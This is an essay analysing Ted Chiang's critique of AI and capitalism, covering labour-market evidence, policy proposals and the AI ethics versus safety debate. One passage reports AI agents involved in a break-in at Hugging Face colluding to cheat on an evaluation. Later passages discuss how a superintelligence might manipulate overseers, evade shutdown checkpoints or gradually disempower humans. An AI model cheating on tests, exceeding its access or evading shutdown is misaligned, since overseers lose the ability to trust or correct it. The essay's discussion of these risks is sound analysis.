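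Other studies suggest smaller or larger effects on employment. A Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict, about 4.5% of the expected total. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who estimated the 1.5 million shortfall say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

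The evidence on wages is less clear. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares American occupations and finds that pay grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit on its exposure scale. But the gap was already 3.9 points in 2015–19, before generative AI existed, so AI might explain about 2.7 of the 6.5 points. The paper finds no significant link between exposure and employment growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that employers adjusted the number of jobs but not base pay.

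*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) gives a far larger estimate. It compares groups with different exposure to AI before and after 2023, and attributes a wage decline of about 17.5% in the first year to each standard deviation of exposure. AI alone seems very unlikely to have caused this in a year when Chinese companies were only starting to release their chatbots to the public. The analysis controls for other shocks of the period, but an unmeasured one may have hit the same workers.

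So far, companies have not replaced workers on the scale that Chiang's essay suggests. The best-documented losers are young people looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI, and some of the gains seem to have gone to senior employees, who are also labour. But employment figures could miss part of what Chiang has in mind, because a worker who accepts worse conditions for fear of replacement still counts as employed. Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, describes bosses who use new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilize them.

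### Who should fix it

A common reply to worries like Chiang's is that the state can tax the gains from AI and pay everyone a universal basic income. Chiang included some version of a basic income in his Scandinavian thought experiment of 2021, so he is not against generous states. In 2023 he objected to AI researchers who make the problem worse and leave others to solve it. In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, he writes that by building AI to do people's jobs, they concentrate wealth so much that only government intervention can prevent "societal collapse".

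Welcoming this prospect because it would finally force governments to act would be close to accelerationism, the view that capitalism is overcome by worsening its effects until it breaks down. But governments may act late or not at all. Workers would also have little power to pressure them, because a strike achieves little when the employer no longer needs the strikers.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, doubts cash payments for a different reason. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that full employment should be the priority. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers in a tight job market have other offers and can demand better pay and conditions. This bears directly on Chiang's concern with power. A basic income would also help a little if it were high enough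 for people to turn down a bad job.

Chiang also argues that if AI developers' technology is as powerful as they claim, they should be able to find uses for it other than "intensifying the ruthlessness of capital", in NAB Amplify's paraphrase. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that companies will take their business away from any developer that puts principles before shareholder value. Finding a use that helps workers may be easier than finding someone to pay for it.

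British workers at Lucas Aerospace ran into this problem in 1974, when the company, which did about half of its business in military contracts, announced restructuring and job cuts. Shop stewards and other employees spent two years on a plan to save the jobs by making socially useful products. According to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*, it contained over 150 product ideas, with market analysis and details of the firm's staff and equipment. The workers had found other uses for their skills and machines, but the decision belonged to the company, and management rejected the plan. The Zinn Education Project writes that people still teach the plan fifty years later and still ask "what if?".

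The commenter who called the Luddites vandals also complained that Chiang makes few points, "none of them actionable". The complaint is mostly fair, since legislators can't vote on "taming capitalism". Others have since made more specific proposals.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information bargain with AI companies as a group. Copying information costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. AI makes this worse because it gets much more out of the information available. A journalist who alone refuses to license her articles has no leverage, because an AI company can use thousands of similar ones. But if most journalists refuse together, the company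 has few substitutes. An organisation representing them could then negotiate payment, limits on how the company uses their work, and reporting requirements.

This proposal fits Chiang's definition of capitalism rather well, since it keeps buying and selling but changes who has power in the deal. Vincent and colleagues raise several of its practical difficulties themselves. They ask governments for explicit protection because competition law may forbid independent producers to bargain jointly. The producers also have to stop developers from getting the same material by other means. Although the proposal extends to consumers and communities who generate data, it offers less to workers whose jobs leave few records worth buying.

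Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. Schneier and Sanders have more confidence in it. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments to tax profits adequately and redistribute them, and regulators to enforce antitrust law strongly. They also want corporations to have a legal duty to stakeholders beyond their majority shareholders. They cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers, as an example of AI without a profit motive.

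These reforms would affect the five doctors differently. A tax on the practice's profits would pay for help after four of them had lost their jobs. A duty to stakeholders might affect the decision to cut those jobs, if it covered employees and a court would enforce it. Antitrust could backfire if Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, because a firm with more competitors bears less of the lost demand itself. Brookings suggests more direct rules on where AI may replace human decision-makers and how far employers may monitor their staff.

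Chiang was no more hopeful in an interview with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, published on 30 October 2026 as *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He said it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital". He also found it useful to think of AI as the researcher Ali Alkhatib does, as a political project to move authority from individuals to centralized structures. Schneier and Sanders would not go that far, since they want to keep the technology and the politics separate.

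The word "against" matters in Chiang's remark, because a senior employee who earns more thanks to AI has not necessarily gained any power over her employer. The bargaining proposal may offer an example of what Chiang finds hard to see. Vincent and colleagues want researchers to develop better methods for estimating how much a model depends on particular data, and a guild of journalists could use those estimates to decide what to charge. The AI company could make the same estimates, though, and would have the advantage of holding the model.

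## Is rogue AI the wrong fear? The essay in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

People often run three claims together when they discuss the dangers of AI:

- AI makes corporations more powerful.
- AI is unlikely to develop goals of its own and resist shutdown.
- Attention to rogue AI crowds out attention to corporate power.

Chiang certainly makes the claim about corporations, but he is more guarded about rogue AI. NAB Amplify reports only that he "is not convinced" by that danger, which is weaker than saying it doesn't exist. Someone who isn't convinced of a danger might still want it investigated.

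It is less clear that he makes the claim about attention. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), Chiang calls capitalism a machine that "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". He adds that its best weapon has been a campaign to stop people from considering alternatives. He is complaining that people are distracted from the possibility of a different economy, and he doesn't blame that distraction on those who worry about rogue AI.

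### The reception, and an older quarrel

Schneier called the piece "an excellent essay" within weeks of its publication. TIME singled it out for attacking the power structures that produced the new AI and that AI now reinforces, and quoted Chiang's question about what progress means if working people's lives don't improve. Its critics were mostly commenters on Schneier's blog. No prominent AI safety writer seems to have answered the essay directly. The nearest thing to an exchange concerns an essay Chiang wrote for BuzzFeed in December 2017.

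*Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Chiang discusses Elon Musk's warning that AI is a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Musk's example was an AI with the harmless-looking job of picking strawberries. As Salon (2017) explains, Musk was less afraid of a malevolent machine than of one that destroys humanity by accident. Chiang thought this machine resembled technology companies, which also pursue one goal at any cost, and he concluded that Silicon Valley's capitalists had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

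The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the likeness between corporations and superintelligent AI. He thinks both would optimise for something simple, such as money or paperclips, and ignore most of what humans value. Many Facebook employees know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

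Alexander rejected what he thought was Chiang's conclusion from this, that fears about AI are absurd. He argued that a fusion power plant would resemble a star because the two work in similar ways, and nobody infers from this that fusion power is impossible. He also distrusted the claim that these fears are projection. Some amateur therapists, he wrote, hear a patient worry that her husband hates their children, decide that she is the one who hates them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. He added that the theory behind these fears came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley only took an interest later.

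A commenter called komponisto replied that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang says that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. This comparison would be reassuring about AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang argues the opposite.

This is a fair defence of much of the 2017 essay, but it leaves Chiang without the argument against rogue AI that he wanted to make. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on incomprehensible theorems. Another commenter, petealexharris, answered that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, assuming that most are safe to live with shows a lack of imagination.

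The McKinsey essay has a similar gap. Chiang's metaphor helps the other side a little, because he describes capitalism as fighting off attempts to stop it, though nobody designed it to. If the pursuit of profit can produce that behaviour in an economy, it is harder to dismiss the possibility of the same behaviour in machines that companies build to pursue goals. In a later post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander summarises the mistake he sees in these articles as "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later". The post is about the economist Daron Acemoglu, but Alexander says in passing that he wishes Chiang would stop embarrassing himself too.

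### Is rogue AI only a story?

Chiang had given some reasons for his doubt in his 2021 New Yorker essay on self-improving programs. Two years later he told TIME that a computer that makes itself smarter is "a really interesting story idea", but it is "just jarring" to hear people talk as if it will happen.

It is less jarring now, because AI does a growing share of AI research. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Humans and models had the same computing budget and the same AI agent to write their code, so the tasks mainly tested how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Claude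 Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of them. If the best expert needed 230 hours on a chip, the model would typically need about 100. That efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models read seven recent papers on language technology and propose small follow-up experiments, 415 in all. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models also ranked their own proposals. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was any better than taking the first experiment the model had written down.

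Neither study shows a program redesigning itself without end. In *TasteVal*, people set the tasks and the budgets, and a model that picks good experiments still can't run them until chips and electricity are available. Chiang's 2021 argument was about whether self-improvement could continue indefinitely, and a year of rapid progress can't settle that. His remark to TIME has held up less well, as has his description to Ezra Klein of a slow climb from amoeba to chimpanzee.

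There is now evidence of disobedience as well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face had worked together to cheat on an evaluation. Chiang's comparison with McKinsey leaves out this behaviour, since he did not have in mind consultants who deceive their own client. But the behaviour is also very different from the paperclip story, because agents that cheat for a better score may have no aims beyond the test, and their cheating is little evidence of whether they would resist shutdown.

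The evidence of 2026 therefore counts against the view that rogue AI is pure fiction. It is compatible with the milder view that a machine takeover is improbable, but an improbable danger can still deserve more attention than a likely one. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If all of that 5% were extinction, the expected toll in a population of eight billion would be 400 million deaths. Chiang could answer that the 5% is a guess, whereas layoffs are real. That may be right, but then he and the safety researchers disagree about the probability of catastrophe, which the comparison with McKinsey doesn't help to estimate.

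One common reason for giving a low estimate of existential risk from AI is that people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss this "checkpoints" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People could decide not to build a superintelligence, or not to give it weapons or a fully automated economy, and they could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after its creation would work, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and manipulate the people in charge.

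Chiang's view of corporations is also a reason to doubt the earlier checkpoints. If companies do whatever pays, they may build the dangerous system anyway, and the people who could switch it off may own shares in the company. Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, offers some evidence of this pressure. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align a superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. A year later the team no longer existed, and according to a report that Lovely cites, it never received the full 20%. So anyone who accepts Chiang's claim about corporations has a reason to worry more about rogue AI. Lovely blames commercial competition for many recent dangerous practices, but he thinks the deeper cause is competition in general, not just capitalism,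 and he finds competition between countries even scarier.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many of Chiang's allies in AI ethics make the distraction argument, whether or not he does. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises. The argument is about cause and effect, so at least parts of it are testable.

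Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The argument then assumes that these effects distract people from present harms. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party, but its steps are explicit enough for readers to check.

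Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives already had a lot of influence, and powerful industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

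Their examples are better evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms than that extinction talk has not set back efforts to address them. Showing the latter would require knowing how many bills Newsom would have signed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The point about executives is stronger. In the Current Affairs interview, Lovely sees some truth in the suspicion, common on the left, that executives use extinction talk to advertise their products or put off regulation. But he also notes that Sam Altman has spoken much less about such dangers as he has come closer to power and profit. If such talk were good advertising, one would expect him to do more of it.

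Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI. In the first study, the existential items raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, rather than distracting people from those harms.

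The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest study found no such effect, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

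This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point in its review of the research, listing funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open questions. The experiments also didn't test the distraction Chiang complains about, because they didn't measure whether reading about rogue machines makes people less willing to imagine a different economic system.

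### Where the camps overlap

Many people hold both worries. In the interviews, signatories of the pause letter expressed fears about jobs and power concentration, and a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who work in AI safety, includes concentrated power among the dangers. Lovely is a clear example. According to Lovely's biography at Clearer Thinking, Chiang has referenced his writing in The New Yorker, presumably meaning Lovely's article on McKinsey. Lovely has since published *Obsolete*, a book about the race to replace human workers, and he also takes the risk of extinction seriously. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) uses an example from the book to show how badly AI fits the usual political divisions, with Musk and a large trade union on one side and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the right-wing investor Marc Andreessen on the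 other.

The two worries are closest in the idea of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question of why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Voting, strikes and consumer choice are part of the answer, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies and governments need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, such as coffee, so other companies grow coffee. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has a reason to educate the population and keep it fairly content.

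AI could remove that need. If it does most work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for a government to protect human jobs. Anyone who holds back from using AI loses out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no machine ever rebels. They also say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Their argument comes from within AI safety, but it matches Chiang's point about obedience.

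They write that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, which no longer fits after this year's record low. Their theory would predict a falling share, but most of the decline came before generative AI, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

Kulveit and colleagues differ most from Chiang on who ends up with the power. He expects shareholders to win, while they warn that power may pass to the AI systems themselves, at the expense of shareholders too. Suppose the owner of a company insists on approving every important decision its AI makes. A rival that lets its AI decide alone moves faster and takes her customers, so she does the same. Some years later she still owns the company, but she no longer understands what it does and can't direct it.

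A workers' cooperative would be under the same pressure, so a change of ownership might solve Chiang's problem but would not solve this one. A universal basic income would not solve it either. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people living comfortably on such payments while more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In their worst case, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

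Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in several suits against AI companies, takes a position between these two in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026). Like Chiang, he worries most about AI that works as intended, and he calls literal human extinction an "esoteric" concern. But he expects many owners of capital to lose as well. A company that replaces its experts with a purchased AI can produce the same work for less, but so can every competitor that buys the same AI, and the company soon has nothing special left to sell. In his account, the winners are a handful of AI companies, and everyone else comes to depend on them even for basic needs.

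Butterick also gives some evidence of what happens when a state stops needing its taxpayers. In 2023 the US government got 84% of its revenue from income and payroll taxes. Many oil states need their people's taxes much less. The Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits and tax them lightly, but do not let them choose their rulers. Venezuela was a stable democracy for decades before a president used oil money to consolidate his power. But Norway, which found oil in the 1960s and later put its surplus revenue into a public fund that now holds over $2 trillion, is still a robust democracy.

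Norway is an encouraging example for Chiang's Scandinavian thought experiment, but only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Norwegians still staff the country's hospitals, schools and oil platforms, so their government has always needed them.
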